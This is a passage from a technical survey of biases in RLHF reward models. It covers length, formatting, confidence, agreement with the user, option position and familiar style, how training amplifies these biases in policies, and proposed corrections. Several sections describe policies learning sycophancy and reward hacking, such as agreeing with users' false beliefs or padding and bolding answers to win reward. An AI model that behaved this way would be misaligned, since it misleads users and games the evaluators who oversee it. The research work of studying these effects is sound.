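| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
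| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it seems to have been close to chance even without hedging.

When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in at most 10% of cases on each of the four datasets. This is harder to justify than a small penalty for hedging a correct answer, which is easy to defend because the hedge makes the advice less useful. A policy trained on such scores would rarely gain reward by admitting doubt.

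The bias towards confidence isn't universal. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged form of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It preferred the plain form of a correct answer in 84.6% of cases where it could identify that answer, but in only 23.5% of cases where it couldn't. So on this dataset, its preference for confident wording roughly tracked whether it could identify the correct answer.

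Fein and colleagues also labelled each correct answer as low, medium or high confidence, then checked whether the reward models gave higher scores to higher confidence on questions they could answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and close to zero for the other two models.

JudgeBiasBench suggests a much smaller effect. A confident tone overturned 6.3% of Skywork-Llama-8B's correct judgements, whereas the same model lost 27.1 points in the multiple-choice test. This is probably because the hedge makes up most of a one-sentence answer in the multiple-choice test, while the responses in JudgeBiasBench come from ordinary conversations and give the model much more to judge. The size of a bias may therefore depend on how much other evidence a response contains.

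### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, by adding "I think the answer is" and one of the options to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without this suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave it the highest score 24% to 63% of the time.

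DeBERTa picked the user's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked nearly every correct suggestion, but also more than half of the wrong ones, so its accuracy when users were right partly reflects agreement rather than knowledge. Results also varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B followed the user's mistake on 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions but 51.0% of GSM8K questions.

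Adding any sentence to the prompt could have caused some of these changes, since the test used only questions the model had previously answered correctly. A control with an irrelevant remark would show how many changes arose this way.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for flattery with questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. They compared neutral replies with ones that praised or validated the user. People chose the sycophantic reply about half of the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate, while GPT-4o and the other language model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. But the reward models often disagreed with people about individual pairs, so the similar rates don't mean that they share people's judgement of when agreement is appropriate.

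### The position of an option

The order of options in a multiple-choice question can affect a reward model's scores, although the model scores one response at a time and so can't favour whichever response comes first. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D and measured accuracy at each position. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions was as high as 27.7 points for DeBERTa on GSM8K questions, and below 1 point for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU.

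When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models were more accurate if it came first. Skywork-Llama-8B had an accuracy gap of 24.3 points on GSM8K and none on BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks. The user sets the order of the options, so a policy can't exploit this bias by rearranging them, but it could still learn to favour the first option when it is unsure.

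### Familiar writing

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took ten language models and calculated how probable each one found a response. Simple or common text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median of the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

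Here $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Dividing by the number of bytes makes log-probabilities comparable across responses of different lengths and across models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −0.50 per byte under one model and a median of −0.60 under the other models. The difference is +0.10, so the response is unusually typical of the first model. The last step is to correlate these differences with the rewards for 4,800 responses written by 24 language models.

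The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but some individual ones were much larger.

| Reward model | Average size | With Qwen2.5-7B | With the panel model closest to its base | With Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
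| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not in the panel | 0.16 |

All five reward models have their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, including the two based on Llama. They therefore don't simply favour their own base model's style, which would have put the highest values in the fourth column. The preference data may contain many responses in a style similar to Qwen's. DeBERTa also has a negative correlation of −0.23 with Gemma-2-9B, slightly stronger than its positive correlation with Qwen.

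Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also be better than text typical of the older Llama-2, and the measure can't separate style from quality. It also pools responses to different prompts, so some of the correlation may come from prompts that get high scores whatever the response, as with a pooled correlation between length and reward.

A bias towards familiar writing would matter most when the reward model and the policy belong to the same model family. If the reward model favours the family's usual phrasing, the policy starts with higher rewards without having learned anything, and it scores higher than an equally good policy from another family. The advantage would mostly cancel out in best-of-n sampling, where one policy writes all the candidates, but selection could still favour those with the most typical phrasing.

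Fein and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better PPO results when the policy and reward model came from the same family. Inflated rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Malik and colleagues measured performance on separate tasks. Using a policy and reward model from the same family can therefore improve training but also make the reward a poor basis for comparing policies.

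When a reward model appears to favor language models from its own family, part of that preference may be for their formatting. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight policies with a Llama-based reward model, then again with a version they had trained to ignore bold text and lists. In the second ranking, Llama-3-70B fell from second to fifth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first.

A model may also favor its own responses when judging them against others. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) compared how often models chose their own responses to legal questions with how often those responses were the correct choice according to the reference labels. It concluded that this self-preference was not a major source of error in its tests.

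### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may already have some of its preferences before it is trained on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that this happens with values. There is also some evidence that it happens with preferences about writing. Fein and colleagues report that Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

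Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B have the same size and training procedure but different base models, so they can be compared fairly directly. The Llama version followed users' wrong suggestions more often (30.8% against 23.7%), but matched confidence to correctness better (0.35 against 0.18). This suggests that the base model matters, although some of the difference could be due to chance because each model was trained only once.

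A reward model's biases may also depend on which version of a language model it was built on. In JudgeBiasBench, adding specific but irrelevant detail overturned 38.2% of correct judgements for the AllenAI model built on the base version of Llama 3.1, and 18.9% for the one built on the Instruct version.

A reward model can also prefer formatting that never appears in its preference data. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without bold text still preferred it in 57.5% of test pairs, though this is barely outside the range expected by chance. It may have inherited the preference from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model it started from, which uses a lot of bold text in its responses. ArmoRM more clearly inherited its near-total preference for bold text from an earlier reward model, FsfairX, which already had it.

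### Which biases a named attribute could expose

ArmoRM's verbosity head gives a reader some chance of noticing length bias. Most of the other biases have no corresponding head.

| Bias | Closest ArmoRM head | Multi-attribute models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Style and readability, for code only | ArmoRM, URM, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
| Confidence | Honesty | None |
| Agreement with the user | None | None |
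| Position of an option | None | None |
| Familiar writing | None | None |

The last column covers the experiments in this section. The evidence on confidence, agreement, position and familiar writing comes from single-score models and language model judges, so ArmoRM might do better or worse on these tests. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* provides some direct evidence on social bias, because it includes ArmoRM among its five models.

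A bias without its own head still affects the score through other heads. When bold text raises ArmoRM's total, for example, the increase appears under helpfulness, correctness or another listed attribute. Recording all nineteen scores for the 200 bold-text pairs would show which heads respond to bold text. The honesty head needs a similar check, since GPT-4's honesty ratings might reward a confident tone.

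Adding a head for agreement might not help much. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of their five reward models to distinguish agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with one who is right. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones. A linear head on these features would probably give both kinds of agreement similar scores, so subtracting its output would also penalise responses for agreeing with users who are right.

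## What biased rewards do to the trained model

Training changes how often a policy produces different responses, while best-of-n sampling only selects among responses the policy already produces. A small but consistent reward for length or bold text can therefore train the model to write longer responses or use bold text more often.

### From a small gap in reward to a habit

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty follows the formula from which DPO is derived:

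$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good answers to a question, each half of the time. The reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the longer answer $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the shorter one, or 88% of the time.

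Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that people choose the longer answer only 55% of the time. The objective doesn't require the policy to match that percentage. The policy earns more reward every time it gives the longer answer, and only the KL penalty limits how often it does so. If people prefer one answer by odds of $o$ to 1, the optimal policy multiplies its starting odds of giving that answer by $o^{1/\beta}$, which is $o^{10}$ when β is 0.1.

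Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Doubling the rewards in this example would make the longer answer 55 times as likely as the shorter one, without changing the reward model's rankings.

The effect also depends on how often the policy showed the feature before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a feature's rate:

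$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the starting rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without the feature. If the feature always adds 0.2 to the reward and nothing else varies, the rates change as follows:

| Rate before training | Rate under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% |
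| 90% | 99% |

A bias therefore has the most room to act where the policy sometimes shows the feature and sometimes doesn't.

### Planting a bias to see where it goes

A policy that writes more lists after training may have picked up a bias, or the lists may have come with better answers. Researchers can test whether the reward is responsible by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's formatting bias carries over to the policy trained with it. They used the reward models from their 2024 study of formatting. The baseline was trained on pairs without bold text or lists, and the other versions were trained with a few added pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both. Each reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO. The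 reward model with added bold pairs produced a policy that used more bold text than the baseline's policy did. Because only the reward models' training data differed, this is causal evidence that the bias carries over.

The baseline reward model also made the policy use more bold text and lists than before. This result is harder to interpret because the reward model still slightly preferred bold text, but formatted responses may also have been better in other ways.

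In a second experiment, the team started from a Llama model that rarely used bold text. They used a reward model with both planted biases, and the added pairs made up about 2% of its data.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
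| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Both versions of DPO used the same total number of prompts, but the three-round version generated new responses at the start of each round. Its first round used only a third of the prompts and already produced about as much formatting as the one-round version. The later rounds added far more, probably because more prompts now had formatted responses for the biased reward model to favor. If 0.4% of responses contain bold text, fewer than 2% of prompts will have any bold text among their five responses, compared with about 19% if 4.2% of responses contain it.

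These increases are before-and-after comparisons, so the planted bias may not explain all of them. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained the same starting model using a reward model with no planted bias, and the resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

Best-of-n selection had a milder effect. As n grew, selecting with the doubly biased reward model raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

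Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a bias unrelated to quality. They added a signature to many of the responses in UltraFeedback pairs and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour first names associated with women and with Black people. When a pair contained the same response twice under different names, the annotators chose the name associated with women by odds of about 2.6 to 1.

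DPO raised the probability that a 0.5-billion-parameter policy gave to names associated with women from 0.50 to 0.96, and to names associated with Black people from 0.52 to 0.99. An 8-billion-parameter policy changed almost as much. Because the labels were the only source of the bias, this is some of the clearest causal evidence that training amplifies annotators' preferences.

Even so, the policy stopped far short of the theoretical optimum. With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that the odds of a name associated with women would rise to about 13,000 times their starting value, but after 1,000 training steps they had risen only to about 27 to 1. The formula gives the direction and limit of the change, but training may end long before the policy reaches that limit.

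### Habits that the preference data barely contain

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that a policy can develop a strong habit even when the data show almost no preference for it. The study tested whether averaging several reward models would prevent reward hacking. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data.

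The reward models disagreed much more about the responses of policies trained against them, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Averaging their scores helped with the errors specific to each model. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble whose members came from five separate runs.

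However, averaging could not remove errors that all the reward models shared:

- In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- In summarisation, people preferred slightly longer summaries. RLHF with the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries, and a measure of how much they copied from the source text also doubled.
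- With a reward for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

The list result shows that counting features in chosen and rejected responses is not enough to find a bias. The reward models may have learned to favour something that often accompanies lists. Only three of the five members raised the share of responses with lists to about half, so the strength of the effect seems to depend partly on chance differences in pretraining. The study didn't include a comparison with a reward that ignored lists or length, so it can't show how much of each change was a mistake.

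### Why length grew and markdown barely did

Ferrara and colleagues also trained policies on MultiPref, a dataset of real human judgements that records who made each one. Removing ties left 30,847 judgements from 227 annotators. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair, and as formatted if it contained markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Annotators chose long responses over the shorter alternative by odds of 2.7 to 1, and formatted responses over unformatted ones by the same odds.

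Standard DPO made the smaller policy's responses 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third. The share with markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. On the 300 test prompts, that is about ten more formatted responses.

The researchers argue that the policy did learn the formatting bias, but that the markdown rate is a poor way to detect it. They used the policy's implicit reward, which measures how much training raised or lowered a response's probability, to predict annotators' choices on held-out pairs. The predictions were 6.6 points more accurate when the two responses differed in markdown formatting than when they didn't. The gap for length was 12.6 points. A policy that had learned nothing about annotators' taste for markdown should show little or no markdown gap.

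This explains how the bias could be present without being obvious, but not why it had so little effect on what the policy wrote. The paper doesn't test possible causes. The policy may have had fewer chances to learn about markdown than about length, since the responses differed in length in 58.7% of judgements but in markdown in only 26.4%. The measure may also miss some of the change, because it adjusts the markdown rate for length and so leaves out any formatting that came with longer answers. The policy's markdown rate started at 58%, so a lack of room to increase doesn't explain the small effect.

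### A loss that allows for biased annotators

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, adds one term to the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(u + \theta_k\,\Delta\right)$$

The usual DPO quantity $u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The new parameter $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias towards a feature the developer named, such as length. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The developer trains $\theta_k$ together with the policy and discards $\theta_k$ afterwards.

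Suppose θ is 0.8, close to the value that the smaller model learned for length. At the start of training, $u$ is zero and standard DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. BA-DPO gives a weight of 0.31 to a pair in which the longer response won, because bias partly explains the result, and 0.69 to a pair in which the shorter one won despite the bias. Longer responses win 73% of the time in MultiPref, so the net push towards length falls from 0.23 with standard DPO to 0.04 with BA-DPO.

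In the table, "gap" is the difference in prediction accuracy described above. BA-DPO uses one θ for all annotators here, and its length and markdown results come from separate training runs.

| Policy | Length (tokens) | Length gap (points) | Responses with markdown | Markdown gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before DPO | 289 | – | 58.3% | – |
| 0.5B, DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 6.6 |
| 0.5B, BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 59.2% | 0.4 |
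| 8B, before DPO | 310 | – | 56.0% | – |
| 8B, DPO | 378 | 9.5 | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| 8B, BA-DPO | 344 | 3.4 | 53.6% | 3.3 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. It used the same judgements as DPO and differed only in the loss, so that half is due to how DPO treats annotators' preference for length. The rest might be remaining bias or useful detail. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that length has no natural target.

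BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift on the planted names, where the right answer is known. When each simulated annotator had a separate θ, it also recovered their individual biases, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. The separate θs barely changed the policy, because it is not given the annotator's identity and can only learn what annotators have in common.

The researchers prove that preference data can't be used to tell whether a shared preference is a bias. If every annotator's θ falls and the reward for the feature rises by the same amount, the model predicts the same choices, so someone has to decide whether the preference is a mistake. By default, BA-DPO treats it as one and leaves the policy's rate roughly where it started, including any bias that was already there. The developer also has to name every feature. When the team named only one of the two planted biases, BA-DPO removed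 28% of that one and 1% of the other.

### Flattery and overconfidence

Shapira and colleagues show that, with a strong KL penalty, training makes a policy more sycophantic if replies that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average reward than replies that correct it. With a weaker penalty, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives far more weight to the highest rewards.

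Suppose half of a policy's replies correct the user and get a reward of 0.1. The other half agree with the user, and 98% of those get a reward of 0 while 2% get 0.8, for an average of 0.016. With β at 1, training lowers the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.1, it raises the share to 96%, and nearly all of those are the replies that get 0.8. A developer who compared only the average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall.

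Shapira and colleagues also measured these reward gaps across several models, datasets and ways of adding bias. Gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. This is stronger evidence than the observation that models become more sycophantic after RLHF, which doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other parts of training.

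The link between biased rewards and the trained model's behaviour is weaker for overconfidence. Fein and colleagues found that current reward models penalise hedging, but they call reward hacking only a "potential source" of overconfidence in trained models. Lamparth and colleagues used one of those reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. The policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level unless they added a length penalty. A policy therefore doesn't always pick up its reward model's bias. This policy may have rarely hedged to begin with, leaving little for training to change.

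### When the judge has the same bias

If the judge also favours long or formatted responses, a policy that has learned the bias will appear to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They then used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, and found more cases where further RLHF made responses worse.

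The BA-DPO experiments had a similar problem. The judge, a small Skywork reward model, ranked the 8-billion-parameter policies almost exactly by length, with scores from 4.9 for the shortest responses to 6.7 for the longest. BA-DPO scored 6.1, below DPO's 6.5, but its shorter responses could explain the entire difference. The team could control for formatting by removing the markdown before scoring, but they had no equivalent for length, so they relied on the gap in prediction accuracy.

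AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a baseline's, is the best-known benchmark to have corrected for length bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the uncorrected win rates were easy to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 50% of comparisons against its own responses. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised this to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

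Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right) + c\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $a$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second is the effect of length, and the tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. The third accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the adjusted win rate. Suppose we ignore difficulty, and a model has no general advantage, but its responses are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. Its raw win rate would be 65% and its adjusted rate 50%.

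With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same requests for detail or brevity. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's human voters may also respond to surface features.

Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the new ranking. This fits the idea that they had gained from the judge's length bias, but it is only a correlation. These models differ from the others in many ways, and nobody tested the effect of changing their reward.

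The length adjustment is also an estimate. If a model's longer responses win because they contain more useful information, the regression can attribute that advantage to length and remove it. Adjusted win rates can also still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

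The formula also has no term for formatting. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of DPO raised the adjusted win rate from 10.2% to 33.1%, while the share of responses containing bold text rose from 0.4% to 26.9%. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favours bold text, so some of that gain may come from formatting. In one of their examples, GPT-4 chose the more rigorous of two answers to a question about a shadow's length, then switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold.

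## Ways to correct a biased reward model

A developer can correct a bias before training by changing the preference data, during training by changing the reward model's design, or afterwards by adjusting its scores or features. Corrections after training usually take the least work, because they leave most or all of the reward model unchanged. A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct the policy's loss, as BA-DPO does.

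### Changing the preference data

Length balancing removes preference pairs until length no longer predicts which response people chose. If the chosen response is 50 to 60 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 50 to 60 tokens shorter in 200, the developer drops 100 pairs from the larger group, then repeats this for each remaining 10-token range. The method needs no new labels, but it discards data. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, length balancing left one reward model barely better than guessing.

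Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data can also correct a biased reward model. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. The same method works for other features if a language model can rewrite responses to add or remove them.

*BiasReducer* tests this approach by further training five existing reward models on a mixture of ordinary pairs and counterfactual pairs for features such as length, formatting and confidence. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 52.5% to 54.5%. A second procedure, RRM, which builds extra pairs from the existing data, reached 56.7%. Both procedures were baselines for a competing method and started from finished reward models, so training on such pairs from the beginning might work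 better.

### A separate head for length

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the reward model two heads on the same backbone, one for quality and one for length. During training, the reward is the sum of the two. Afterwards, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head. The training loss has three parts:

$$-\log\sigma\left(r^Q_w + r^L_w - r^Q_l - r^L_l\right) \;+\; \lambda_L\left(|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)\right) \;+\; \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^\top|$$

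Here $r^Q$ and $r^L$ are the quality and length rewards, the subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses, $L$ is length in tokens, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is lowest when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it. The third pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards a right angle, so that the heads use different features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the last two parts, so the team normalised the weights. Both λs were 1.

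The team trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, without the third part of the loss | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
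| Two heads, full loss | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The Kendall rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by less than a point. But judging by the last two columns, the quality head still picks the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. This is possible because the loss measures correlation pooled across a batch of different prompts.

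ODIN also improved the policies trained with it. The team trained Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies' responses with the starting model's. To limit the effect of GPT-4's own length bias, they compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths. At 210 tokens and above, the policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when those were trained with a tuned length penalty. Eight students who compared responses at three matched lengths also preferred ODIN's.

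### When the longer answer was the right choice

Bu and colleagues compared length balancing and ODIN with an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, again starting from Vicuna-7B. They also proposed a third method, which keeps ODIN's length head but adds a head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + a(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

The weight $a(x)$ can be high for a request like "Explain to me like I'm five" and low for a question about what makes garlic spicy. The last column below shows the average response length after PPO. The starting policy's responses averaged 198 tokens.

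| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the chosen response was longer | Errors when it was shorter | Tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive length weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Length balancing and ODIN both lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer response. Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods suppress length even when annotators had good reason to prefer a longer answer.

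The second conclusion needs some caution. The researchers counted a pair as "length-sensitive" whenever the longer response won, but a longer response can win because it is correct. The ordinary reward model made few errors on these pairs partly because it nearly always picked the longer response, and the same tendency made it get 64.2% of the other pairs wrong. A correction that removes this tendency will make more errors on the length-sensitive pairs and fewer on the others. If annotators shared the length bias, some of the lost accuracy was only agreement with their mistakes.

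The adaptive method did better than the other two corrections with every backbone, but it beat the ordinary reward model only with Vicuna-7B. With Llama 3 8B, its accuracy was 63.3%, against 64.5% for the ordinary model. After PPO with Vicuna-7B, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive method's policy in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, and preferred the ordinary policy in 28%. Against the same ordinary policy, ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the length-balanced policy won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may have penalised ODIN's and the length-balanced policy's responses for being short, but the adaptive policy won more often than it lost even though its responses were also shorter than the ordinary policy's.

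### Subtracting a fitted curve

The simplest correction after training is a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. Someone has to choose its size, and it is the same for every reward model unless they tune it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

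$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{length})$$

The length bias $b$ can be estimated by fitting a smooth curve to reward as a function of length, using a large set of scored responses. Locally weighted regression does this by fitting a short straight line around each length, with more weight on responses close to that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected reward gap between two responses is the original gap minus the gap that the curve predicts from their lengths.

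Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters have an average reward of 1.0, and those of about 2,000 characters average 1.6. Response A has 1,000 characters and a reward of 1.3, and response B has 2,000 characters and a reward of 1.7. B's reward is 0.4 higher, but the expected difference from length alone is 0.6, so A scores 0.2 higher after the correction.

The method needs no preference labels, and it can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one CPU. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, with larger gains for models that had a stronger length bias. Using the corrected rewards to choose DPO pairs raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for all four combinations of policy and reward model tested. The paper also applies the method to bias from markdown formatting.

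The correction's main assumption is that longer responses are no better on average. If they are better, the correction penalises useful detail, as ArmoRM's verbosity penalty can. The curve is also fitted to responses to all prompts together, which explains why it didn't reduce the average correlation within prompts in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

### Removing a direction from the features

Fein and colleagues correct the features that the scoring layer reads. They first collect pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a concise and a verbose correct solution to the same GSM8K question. They record the reward model's features at the last token of each answer, average the two groups separately, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction $p$. For any new response with features $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

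$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α at 1, this removes the direction completely. A smaller α removes only part of it.

In an invented case with two features, concise answers average (1, 1) and verbose ones average (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $p$ = (0.8, 0.6). The scoring layer gives the features weights of 1 and 2.

| Response | Features | Reward before | Reward after |
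|---|---|---|---|
| Average concise answer | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.2 |
| Average verbose answer | (5, 4) | 13 | 0.2 |
| A correct concise answer | (1, 2) | 5 | 1.0 |
| A wrong verbose answer | (5, 3) | 11 | −0.6 |

For the wrong verbose answer, $p^\top h$ is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. Subtracting 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.36, −0.48), and the reward is 0.36 − 0.96 = −0.6. The average concise and verbose answers now have the same reward, and the correct answer has a higher reward than the wrong one. If the verbose and concise answers used to find $p$ also differed in clarity, the method would remove some of that difference too.

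Unlike a length penalty, this correction works on biases both for and against verbosity. DeBERTa was biased towards verbose solutions, and removing the direction lowered its accuracy on them from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B was biased against verbose solutions, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed for the four newer models.

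The researchers then checked for side effects and tested best-of-64 selection:

| Average over five reward models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Size of within-prompt length correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of the selected answer, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.8% |

The drop on RewardBench 2 is small, and most of it comes from DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which each lost about 2 points. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

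The gain on GSM8K comes entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by 0.2 points or less, which is consistent with their length correlations on GSM8K being close to zero before the correction. For AlpacaEval, the team also had to find new directions, using the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 separate prompts. A developer may therefore need to repeat this step for each kind of task.

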